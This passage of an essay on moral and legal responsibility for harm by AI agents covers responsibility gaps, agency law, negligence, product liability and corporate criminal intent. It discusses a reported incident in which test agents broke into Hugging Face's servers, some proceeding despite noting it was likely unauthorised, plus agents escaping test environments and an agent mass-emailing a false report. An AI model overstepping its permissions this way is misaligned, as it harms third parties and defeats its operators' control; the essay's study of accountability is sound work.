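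Other philosophers accept that there is a gap but think Matthias misdescribed it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent and describe "control gaps" instead, in which someone has less control than morality requires. Their approach shifts attention to the period before the harm, when anyone who finds that she cannot adequately control an agent has a reason to fix that or not to run it. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposedly new problem reduces to the old ones of many hands and collective agency. OpenAI's case gives this some support, because different teams there had different pieces of the evidence, which could also have happened at a ferry company.

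*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes furthest in rejecting the responsibility gap, which it calls a mirage. It argues that AI systems built to optimise a score cannot respond to norms, so they cannot carry any share of responsibility. It assigns responsibility to designers for how they build a system, to deployers for where they use it and to operators for checking its work, and concludes that AI concentrates human responsibility instead of spreading it out. That conclusion does not follow, because a hurricane's lack of responsibility does not make anyone more responsible for the damage. Each person's share still depends on what she did and could have known.

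*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls those who think the gap cannot be closed "fatalists" and those who think existing institutions can handle it "deflationists". The deflationists have the better case for incidents like the one at OpenAI, because so many people had warnings and some power to act on them. The fatalists' case is stronger where everyone took proper care, the system had no record of similar faults, and it still did something terrible.

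### The retribution gap

Even then, someone could compensate the victims. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), distinguishes compensation from punishment. Lawmakers can fill a gap in compensation with strict liability, vicarious liability or an insurance fund, none of which requires that anyone be to blame. They cannot satisfy the wish to punish in these ways.

Danaher argues that as robots do more and cause more harm, victims will want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. People who suffer harm look for someone who deserves to suffer for it, but robots lack the mental capacities that would make them deserve punishment. Their makers will often not have intended the harm, or been reckless or grossly negligent about it, and in a large team each member has only a small share of whatever blame there is.

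Someone who believes in punishing only the guilty might see no problem here, since no guilty person escapes. Danaher accepts this but worries about scapegoats. A public that badly wants to punish someone may blame an engineer whose mistake was minor. Fining the company may not satisfy people. After the 2008 financial crisis, he notes, many people wanted individual bankers and chief executives punished, not only their banks.

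One proposal he considers borrows from the military doctrine of command responsibility. Senior managers at a company that releases autonomous robots would know in advance that they would be held responsible for whatever the robots did. This would give them a strong reason to be careful, and the warning would make it fairer to punish them afterwards. But a manager who had done everything reasonable to prevent the harm would still not deserve punishment. The idea works better as a rule against failing to supervise than as one that makes every harmful act of a robot its manager's crime.

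Danaher later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs someone, and the person who makes it may carry the guilt for years. Letting a machine choose could spare them that guilt. This might be a reason to use software to decide which of two equally sick patients gets the last hospital bed, but it doesn't excuse a company for ending human checks to save money.

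### Whether the AI system could be to blame

List suggests another way to close the gap. If we can blame a company, which is not human, perhaps we could someday blame an AI system. In his view, a brain, a well-organised group of people and a computer can all have beliefs and goals and act on them. He describes group agents as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics.

He acknowledges an important difference between companies and AI systems. People make up a company, so what it thinks and does depends entirely on what they think and do. People only cause an AI system to exist, much as parents cause a child to exist, and parents are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. The comparison is less helpful for current AI agents, because people choose the agents' tasks, run thousands of copies of them, and can switch them off, whereas parents have no such control over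 their adult children.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a good test of List's three conditions, because they wrote out much of their reasoning.

Knowledge is probably the easiest condition for them to meet. Many of the agents had the relevant facts, including that the servers belonged to another company, and some wrote that the attack might be unauthorised. At the time, they had more of the relevant information than anyone at OpenAI. List's condition requires only that the agent has the information or reasonable access to it, so an agent could meet it even though some philosophers would deny that a language model knows anything. Other agents might not meet even this condition. Tallis's agent did not know it had confused two businesses, though it could have found out by checking an address.

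Control is more doubtful. One agent refused to take part and hundreds of others went ahead, so the models were capable of either. But a language model's output usually involves some chance, which may be the only reason two copies act differently. OpenAI's training had also pushed the models towards some of this behaviour. People do not choose their upbringing either, and most of us do not think this removes all their control, but few parents shape a child's motives as directly as a developer shapes a model's.

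The main dispute is about moral agency. An agent that calls an attack "clearly unethical" and declines to join it appears to be making a moral judgment and acting on it. The agent that hesitated and then went ahead because another agent told it to seems to have made such a judgment and then acted against it, as people often do. *Agency and Architectural Limits* would reject both descriptions, because it argues that a system built to optimise can produce sentences about norms without being governed by them. In 2016, Danaher also doubted that a program could have the kind of beliefs and intentions that blame requires, though he was writing before AI systems could discuss their own conduct.

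It would help to know whether the agents' moral reasoning controlled what they did, and whether it would do so reliably in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's later experiments with its standard product instructions and software show that the models' behaviour responds to their surroundings, but so does a thermostat's. These experiments cannot distinguish following a reason from reacting to a prompt. The records support the claim that these agents sometimes acted in line with moral judgments they had written down, but this is not enough to treat them as fit for blame.

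It would also be unclear whether to blame the model, one of the copies that ran for a few days, or all the agents that used the message board. List's account of group agency is a reason for caution about treating those agents as a single agent, since he holds that people who merely cooperate do not become a new agent.

List does not claim that current systems qualify. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap only if holding the group responsible is already justified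 on independent grounds. The second objection is stronger for blame than for money, because a company can agree by contract to pay for harm it did nothing to cause, as insurers do, but cannot become guilty that way.

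## How an AI system's act becomes the company's liability

A civil court needs a legal basis to order a company to pay for harm done by an AI agent, and the five main candidates are legal agency, vicarious liability, negligence, product liability and consumer protection law. Judges developed the first two for human representatives and employees, and both fit software badly. The other three depend on what the company itself did or sold, so a court does not have to treat the software as an actor, but each leaves some victims without a claim.

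### Legal agency and authority

An agent that acts with authority binds the principal. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. An agent has apparent authority if outsiders reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that it has authority.

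Two cases in DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* show how far apparent authority goes. In 2006, the railway company CSX sued a company called Recovery Express for $115,757.36 after a buyer using a Recovery Express email address paid for scrap rail cars with a cheque that bounced. CSX lost because a company email address does not by itself suggest that its holder may buy rail cars. In 1917, by contrast, singers won against Thomas Edison's record company, whose agent had promised them unconditional fees. The company had privately told him to make payment depend on the revenue from each recital, but the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

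These rules would be useful for AI agents that buy and sell things, but they apply only if there is an agent in the legal sense. DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, explains that an agent must be a legal person, which a computer program is not. Legally, a program is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or fax machine.

This does not relieve the user of liability. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for what an employee did on a "frolic" of his own. According to DeMott, the user of a malfunctioning program has no such excuse, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction. Tallis, the company that vets food suppliers, could not argue that its agent exceeded its authority by emailing eleven extra supermarkets, because the agent had no authority in the first place.

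Treating the agent as an instrument makes the email Tallis's, but it does not make sending it a legal wrong. This matters little in contract law, where an offer and an acceptance are usually enough to create an obligation. But someone who sues over an injury or a lost business normally has to prove something more, such as carelessness.

An article in Communications of the ACM proposes treating sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents, to protect both the people who use them and the people who deal with them. Courts could then apply the existing rules on authority. But companies could argue that a program had exceeded its authority, an excuse they now lack. Engineers also may not have designed programs for this role. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have worked hard on getting an agent to do what its user wants but have neglected loyalty and the treatment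 of third parties (such as the bakery in the example), both of which are central to agency law.

### Mobley v. Workday

A company can be a legal agent even though its software cannot. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. He sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers.

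Federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed it a task that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting candidates. Agency law usually makes a principal liable for what its agent did, but the wording of these statutes makes the agent itself liable.

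Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers do not know, so they have not discriminated intentionally, and if the vendor is not liable as their agent, nobody is. She also saw no reason to distinguish between software and a person reading CVs in an office, because the statutes do not. Earlier courts, she noted, had looked at which task the employer delegated and ignored how the agent performed it.

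The ruling does not make every software company an agent. Chang (2026) notes in *Algorithm as Agent* that Lin would exclude the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer used to filter out applicants over forty, because the employer would be making the decision. Chang suggests asking how much weight the software has in the decision. On this test, a vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, but not if its scores are one consideration among several.

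Chang also addresses the requirement that an agent be subject to the principal's control, which is awkward here because employers cannot see how Workday's system ranks people. He replies that a right to control is enough even if the principal rarely uses it, and that employers can cancel the contract, switch off features or overrule a rejection. But nearly every business can cancel a contract with a supplier, so this argument would make almost any supplier an agent. Lin's point about delegated tasks better explains why Workday might be an agent when its customers' electricity company is not.

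In 2024 Lin dismissed the case's claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group whatever anyone intended. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants across the country to join the age claim. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. On 22 June 2026 she let claims under California law and a disability claim go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Lin also ruled in June that, under California law, an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination even if the employer it worked for would not be.

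In the latest reported ruling, in early July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim. Her reason was that an appeal would not bring the end of the case materially closer while the two sides were still exchanging evidence (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

Mobley's argument works only under laws that explicitly cover agents. In October 2025, California widened the definition of an agent in its employment regulations to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional function on its behalf, including through an automated system. The bakery has no comparable statute.

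### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability is very useful to victims of human error, but according to Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, they can't rely on it when an AI system acted and no employee did, because there is no wrong by an employee for which the company could be liable.

If a clerk at Tallis had carelessly confused the two bakeries and emailed twelve supermarkets, Tallis would probably be liable, however well it had trained him. Oddly, it may escape liability for the same mistake by replacing him with software.

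As a remedy, Mihailis Diamantis proposed in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that courts treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's acts as it would be for a human employee's. A court would still have to decide what counts as a wrong by an algorithm, and could ask whether a human employee who did the same thing would have been careless. That test works for the bakery, since a careful clerk would have checked the address. It works less well for a task that no human could do, or for a system that makes fewer but stranger mistakes than people. Orrin and Tallis might also both qualify as the employer, because Orrin controls and profits from the model while Tallis controls and profits from the agent.

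Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that what a person contributed and what the AI system contributed are often impossible to separate. They propose that businesses pay under strict liability or no-fault schemes, without anyone having to identify a wrongdoer. This would be much simpler for victims. Companies would have to pay even for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, which could be seen as the proposal's main strength or its main flaw.

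English law has not moved in this direction. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement, published in July 2026, rejects vicarious liability for the acts of an AI system but discusses non-delegable duties, which a company still owes after giving the work to someone else. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) mentions that these duties can arise in healthcare. A hospital with such a duty to a patient could not end it by assigning part of her treatment to an outside firm, so it probably could not end it by assigning that part to software either.

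The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms is not binding, but it may influence courts. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The Taskforce concludes that existing English law can deal with most harm from AI. Its role includes promoting English law (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026), so it was unlikely to conclude otherwise.

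### The company's own negligence

A negligence claim doesn't require an employee to have committed the harmful act, because the claimant can point to what the company did before the AI system acted. It may have tested the system badly, given it too much access or ignored a warning.

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for a flight, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it suggested that a passenger could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

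Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was just part of the website. He found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The correct policy appeared elsewhere on the site, but customers did not have to check one page against another. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports an award of $812.02.

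Lawyers cite *Moffatt* far more often than they would normally cite a claim that small. A small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, even in Canada, and Air Canada never explained why a chatbot should be legally responsible for its own statements. The decision also covers only one kind of negligence, in which a business gives a customer wrong information and the customer relies on it. The supermarket's buyer could try such a claim against Tallis, but the bakery did not rely on the report and probably never saw it.

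The bakery would do better to sue for defamation, since Tallis sent other people a damaging falsehood about it. US courts usually require a private claimant to show that the defendant was at least careless about the truth, so the bakery would still have to prove that Tallis should have done more checking.

### Negligence as a spending decision

How much checking is enough depends partly on what it costs. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Most precautions only reduce the probability of harm, so their cost should be compared with the expected loss they prevent.

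Suppose a company can buy a $2 million monitoring system for its AI agents. Without it, there is a 1% chance that the agents will cause a $500 million loss, and with it, a 0.1% chance. The expected saving is

(1% − 0.1%) × $500 million = $4.5 million.

That is more than twice the cost, so not buying the system would be negligent under Hand's test. Because the $500 million includes losses to strangers, directors who count only what their own company is likely to pay tend to spend too little.

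The calculation is only as reliable as the 1% estimate, and nobody has a long record of a new kind of accident to base that estimate on. If monitoring always removes nine-tenths of the risk, the answer changes with the estimate as follows.

| Chance of the loss without monitoring | Chance with monitoring | Expected saving | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3% | $13.5 million | Yes |
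| 1% | 0.1% | $4.5 million | Yes |
| 0.3% | 0.03% | $1.35 million | No |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | $0.45 million | No |

The result changes at about 0.44%. Two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether the true figure is 0.3%, which would make the company's choice a sensible saving, or 1%, which would make it negligent. The claimant has to prove her case, so such doubt usually helps the company.

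Uncertainty about the probability of a loss should help companies less than they might hope. If the directors think 1% and 0.1% are equally likely to be right, they should use the average, 0.55%. Monitoring then saves about $2.5 million and is still worth buying. When a loss would be very large, even a modest chance that the higher estimate is right can justify the expense. Ignorance may also be negligent if a cheap test would have narrowed the range. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how much its standard product instructions and software would have reduced such behaviour. A claimant would ask why OpenAI did not run that experiment earlier.

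A claimant can prove negligence and still lose on causation. Suppose the $2 million system reduces the risk only from 1% to 0.55%. It saves $2.25 million, more than it costs, so leaving it out is still negligent. But it would have prevented only 45% of these accidents, so if victims must each show that it would *probably* have prevented their own accident, they will all lose. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares this with medical malpractice, where it is often unclear whether proper treatment would have saved the patient, and suggests borrowing the courts' solutions. Some US states, for example, let patients recover for the loss of a chance. The UK statement also considers whether a claimant can succeed by showing that the defendant's carelessness materially contributed to the harm.

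Even a company that buys every worthwhile safeguard leaves some risk. In the original example, a 0.1% chance of a $500 million loss remains, an expected cost of $500,000, and under negligence law the victims bear all of it. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger from AI agents. People accept the same gap for ordinary driving, but pedestrians know there are cars around, whereas Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was running its test.

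### California's ban on blaming the AI

In 2025 California enacted AB 316, which bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company in California therefore could not repeat Air Canada's argument.

The statute does not create a new claim, and a claimant must still prove negligence or some other wrong. As Baker McKenzie explains, defendants may still bring evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others.

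Foreseeability is likely to cause the most trouble. Tallis cannot argue that it owes nothing because the agent decided by itself to use the mailing list. It can argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to find a mailing list in an old message and write to everyone on it. The same evidence supports both arguments, since an agent's autonomy is usually what makes its behaviour hard to foresee. Courts will have to stop companies from using foreseeability to make the forbidden argument. They could ask whether Tallis could have foreseen the general kind of harm, such as a false report reaching the wrong people, even if not how it would happen. Negligence law often does this already, and Tallis would probably lose on that question.

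### Product liability

In the United States, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries the defect causes. The claimant has to show that what the company sold was a product, that it was defective and that the defect injured her. Courts have not settled whether software is a product, particularly when a company provides it as an online service.

Liability also depends on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a cracked bottle in a sound batch, and the maker is liable even if it was careful. A design defect affects every unit, and courts commonly decide whether a design is defective by weighing the cost of a safer one against the harm it would prevent. For AI systems, this comparison brings back much of the uncertainty about probabilities.

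Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should be classified as a manufacturing defect. If courts agreed, a developer could not defend itself by saying that better data would have cost too much. The classification is debatable because every copy of a model comes from the same data, so poor data looks more like a design defect, which affects every unit, than a manufacturing defect, which usually affects only some.

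The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make European law clearer. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Clifford Chance compares an AI developer's position under the directive to that of the maker of a faulty microwave oven. The directive also allows a court to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

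Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. A family whose home burns down because of a faulty AI heating controller would have a claim. The directive would not cover the bakery's lost contracts or the break-in at Hugging Face.

Liability under the directive also requires a defect. An agent that is as safe as people are entitled to expect may still occasionally do harm, and Clifford Chance identifies this as the case EU law fails to address. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue developers for fault, but withdrew it after criticism from industry.

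Britain has not adopted the new EU rules. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) indicates that strict liability there generally applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product. A company could therefore be strictly liable for harm caused by a model in a robot vacuum cleaner, while someone harmed by the same model on a website could have to prove negligence.

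### Consumer protection

Consumer protection law can apply even where nobody has a good private claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception generally means misleading consumers about something that matters to them, such as how closely the company supervises its AI agents. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended harm.

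The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, applied this to AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson saw no need for new laws yet and accused companies of describing agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. The FTC has since opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation METR. The investigation reportedly covers incidents in which agents got out of their test environments.

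Ferguson's comparison settles the easy case, in which the tool does what the company asked. But no one told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and a company in that position will say it never asked for what its tool did. The better answer is that the company chose to run the tool without adequate safeguards. That argument is about the company's own conduct, so it doesn't depend on what the tool was told.

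Two years earlier, Ferguson had seemed friendlier to AI companies. He dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and the agency cancelled its order after he became chair. The two positions are compatible because the danger in Rytr's case was that customers would misuse a general-purpose tool, whereas OpenAI was running its agents itself.

A speech does not bind a court, or even the next FTC chair. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the bakery could only complain to the agency, which might not act. State laws vary, and the two suits filed against OpenAI in November both rely on California's unfair competition statute.

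### How developers and deployers share liability

OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the Hugging Face attack, so it has no one else in the chain to blame. More often, the developer and deployer are different companies, and each will blame the other. Tallis will say that Orrin sold it a model that mixes up businesses, and Orrin will say that it never told Tallis to email the results to supermarkets without checking them.

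The deployer is usually easier to hold liable than the developer, because it chose the task, gave the agent access to its accounts and could have kept a person in the process. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that, under the UK statement, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists two exceptions that may surprise developers. They could owe a duty of care because they created a "source of danger" or, if they developed the application, because they kept supplying software updates. Orrin would struggle to argue that the bakery's loss was unforeseeable, because it knew that its model sometimes confused businesses with similar names.

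The developer's responsibility also depends on how much of the decision its customer handed over. Chang contrasts *Mobley* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025. A journalist asked ChatGPT a question, received a false answer about Walters and realised within about an hour and a half that it was false. He chose what to ask and judged the answer himself, while in *Mobley*, Workday's customers allegedly let its software reject people before anyone had looked at their applications. Chang argues that a developer that only publishes a model for others to download and run is not the deployer's agent, because the deployer has delegated nothing to the developer.

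If both companies are at fault, a jury can divide the blame. Suppose the bakery has lost $1 million in contracts and a California jury finds Tallis 70% responsible and Orrin 30%. For financial losses like these, California generally lets the victim collect the whole sum from either defendant, which can then seek the other's share from it. If Tallis runs out of money, Orrin could have to pay the full $1 million even though it was only 30% responsible. A wealthy developer therefore has good reason to care how its customers behave.

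The companies can also divide the risk in advance with an indemnity clause, in which one promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Chang regards this as the proper way to share the risk, since the law determines who must pay the victim and the companies can agree by contract on who ultimately bears the cost. This works well between companies of similar bargaining power, but a small deployer may have to accept whatever terms a large developer offers, including a promise to cover the developer's losses from faults that only the developer could have fixed. Such a clause would not bind the bakery, which never signed it and could still sue both companies.

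## How a company is found to have known or intended something

A company can be liable under negligence, product liability and consumer protection law without proof that anyone there meant harm. But most crimes, and some civil wrongs such as fraud, require a guilty mind. Under most ordinary US criminal statutes, as Just Security explains, the prosecutor must show that the defendant acted knowingly. The defendant must have been aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, though not necessarily of the law against it.

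A company has no mind, so courts attribute to it the knowledge and intent of people who work for it. They cannot do the same with an AI system. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that an AI system can carry out the physical part of a crime, such as getting into a protected computer, but cannot supply the mental part. A company that replaces an employee with software may therefore also remove the knowledge or intent that could have led to its conviction.

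### One employee's guilty mind

US federal courts will treat almost any employee's knowledge or intent as the company's. The rule comes from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*, a 1909 Supreme Court case. Two managers in the railway's traffic department had given illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The railway objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court upheld the railway's conviction, reasoning that companies conducted most interstate business and that the government could not control them if they were immune from criminal law.

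The statute in that case expressly made railways liable for their agents' acts, but later courts extended the rule to federal crimes generally. A company is guilty if an employee commits the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, even if the employee is junior or disobeying orders. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent had threatened a supplier, although his manager had told him not to.

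*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". He is probably right, because employees who broke into another company to do well on their employer's test would be acting for the employer's benefit and, at least arguably, within their jobs. But corporate criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, which an AI system does not provide, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes.

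### The directing mind and the senior manager

British courts were much stricter about whose mind counted as the company's. In *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1971), a shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf, and its manager had failed to check. Tesco had a defence if the company had been careful and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords held that the shop manager was another person, because only those who controlled the company, such as its directors, were the "directing mind" whose thoughts were the company's own.

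Under this test, the more layers of management a company has, the harder it is to convict. In 1990 a judge stopped the manslaughter trial of the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise* because there was not enough evidence against any one person senior enough to count as the company. He refused to add several people's failings together.

Parliament has since relaxed the test in two steps. According to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*, from 26 December 2023 a company could be guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager committed it. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which came into force on 29 June 2026, extended this to every crime, including computer misuse. The manager must have acted within her actual or apparent authority. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains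 that a senior manager is anyone with a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or deciding how they are managed. That can include a head of technology or compliance who is not on the board.

Having reasonable procedures to prevent the crime is not a defence for a company under section 250. The section can also apply to foreign companies with no UK establishment, as Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out. But it makes a company liable only if a senior manager has committed a crime, and a manager who did not know what the AI system was doing may not have committed one.

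### Pooled knowledge

Under *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a company can be convicted even when no single employee knew enough. US banks must report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and another knew a second part, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge when they divide up work and should not escape liability by doing so.

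Other courts have been reluctant to follow. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC rejected pooled knowledge as proof that a government contractor, SAIC, had knowingly made false claims for payment. It objected to finding a guilty mind in a company where no employee had one. The *Bank of New England* court itself did not pool intentions. The crime in that case had to be wilful, and the court looked for wilfulness separately, in evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

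A hypothetical crime shows how the tests differ. Suppose it is illegal to run an AI model while knowing both that it has broken its rules before and that nobody is monitoring it. An engineer knows that the model has broken its rules before. The manager in charge of a test knows that nobody is monitoring it. Neither knows what the other knows, and the model breaks into another company's system.

| Test | Whose mind counts | Result when nobody knows both facts | Result if the engineer had told the manager |
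|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Central* (US federal courts) | Any one employee acting within the job and partly for the company's benefit | Not guilty | Guilty |
| *Nattrass* (Britain, before the reforms) | Any one person who controls the company | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless the manager controls the company |
| Section 250 (UK, since June 2026) | Any one senior manager acting within her authority | Not guilty | Guilty, if the manager counts as senior |
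| *Bank of New England* (some US courts) | All employees together | Guilty | Guilty |

A single email from the engineer could therefore make an otherwise innocent company guilty under both the usual American rule and the current British one. This is a bad incentive, because a company benefits when its staff do not pass on warnings. US courts reduce the problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If the manager strongly suspected that the model had broken rules and avoided asking the engineer, not having been told would be no defense.

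But teams often unintentionally fail to share information. At OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know everything that another team had seen in May. Pooling gives companies a reason to fix this. Its weakness is that a large company always has damaging facts scattered among its staff, which are easy to put together after an accident. Pooling seems fairest when the company had a duty to collect the information, as the bank did, and less fair when nobody had reason to connect the facts.

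If a crime required an intention to break into the other system, the company would not be guilty of it under any of the four tests. Neither the engineer nor the manager intended to break in, and combining their states of mind does not produce that intention.

### What the programmer knew

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute, Singapore's highest court looked to the state of mind of the person who wrote the trading software. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade automatically on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the data that its platform used to set prices. B2C2's program then used a default price that its programmer had chosen for times when there was too little market data, and sold ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the usual price. The buyers were traders whose positions Quoine's software was closing automatically. Quoine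 reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it, but no human at B2C2 had been watching the trades. The majority held that when programs that follow fixed rules make a contract, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, from the time he writes the program until the contract is made. B2C2's programmer had set the default price as a precaution, without expecting anyone to trade at it by mistake, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, would have considered what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

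The majority's rule in *Quoine* suits a program whose programmer set the number that caused the problem. It fits a trained model less well, because nobody writes the model's behaviour directly and its developer often discovers it only by testing. The trial judge had already suggested that the law might have to develop differently for AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

A court could adapt the rule by looking at what the people who trained and tested the model had learned about its tendencies before it acted. Developers record a great deal about how their models misbehave, so this would produce useful evidence. But the evidence would usually show only that someone knew the model might do something, which is closer to recklessness than to intention. It would also be unclear whose knowledge counts when several companies are involved. In the bakery example, Orrin's staff knew that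 the model confused similar names, while Tallis's engineer wrote the instructions for the agent that sent the report. Mance's approach avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on any real person's thoughts, but it works better for deciding whether a trade should stand than whether someone is a criminal.

### Why nobody may be guilty of hacking

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current statute.

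*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an AI agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) recounts Weil's analogy of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were more like the first bouncer, since they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, though by means it had forbidden. But a model is not an employee, so the rule that makes the nightclub liable does not apply.

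Weil seems right about criminal hacking, but the warning is too strong if it covers all liability, because a victim could still sue for negligence.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more hopeful about the CFAA. One provision covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage", and they suggest that it could apply to a company that switches off a model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. As Voss points out, though, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Another provision covers knowingly transmitting harmful code, but it requires intentional damage.

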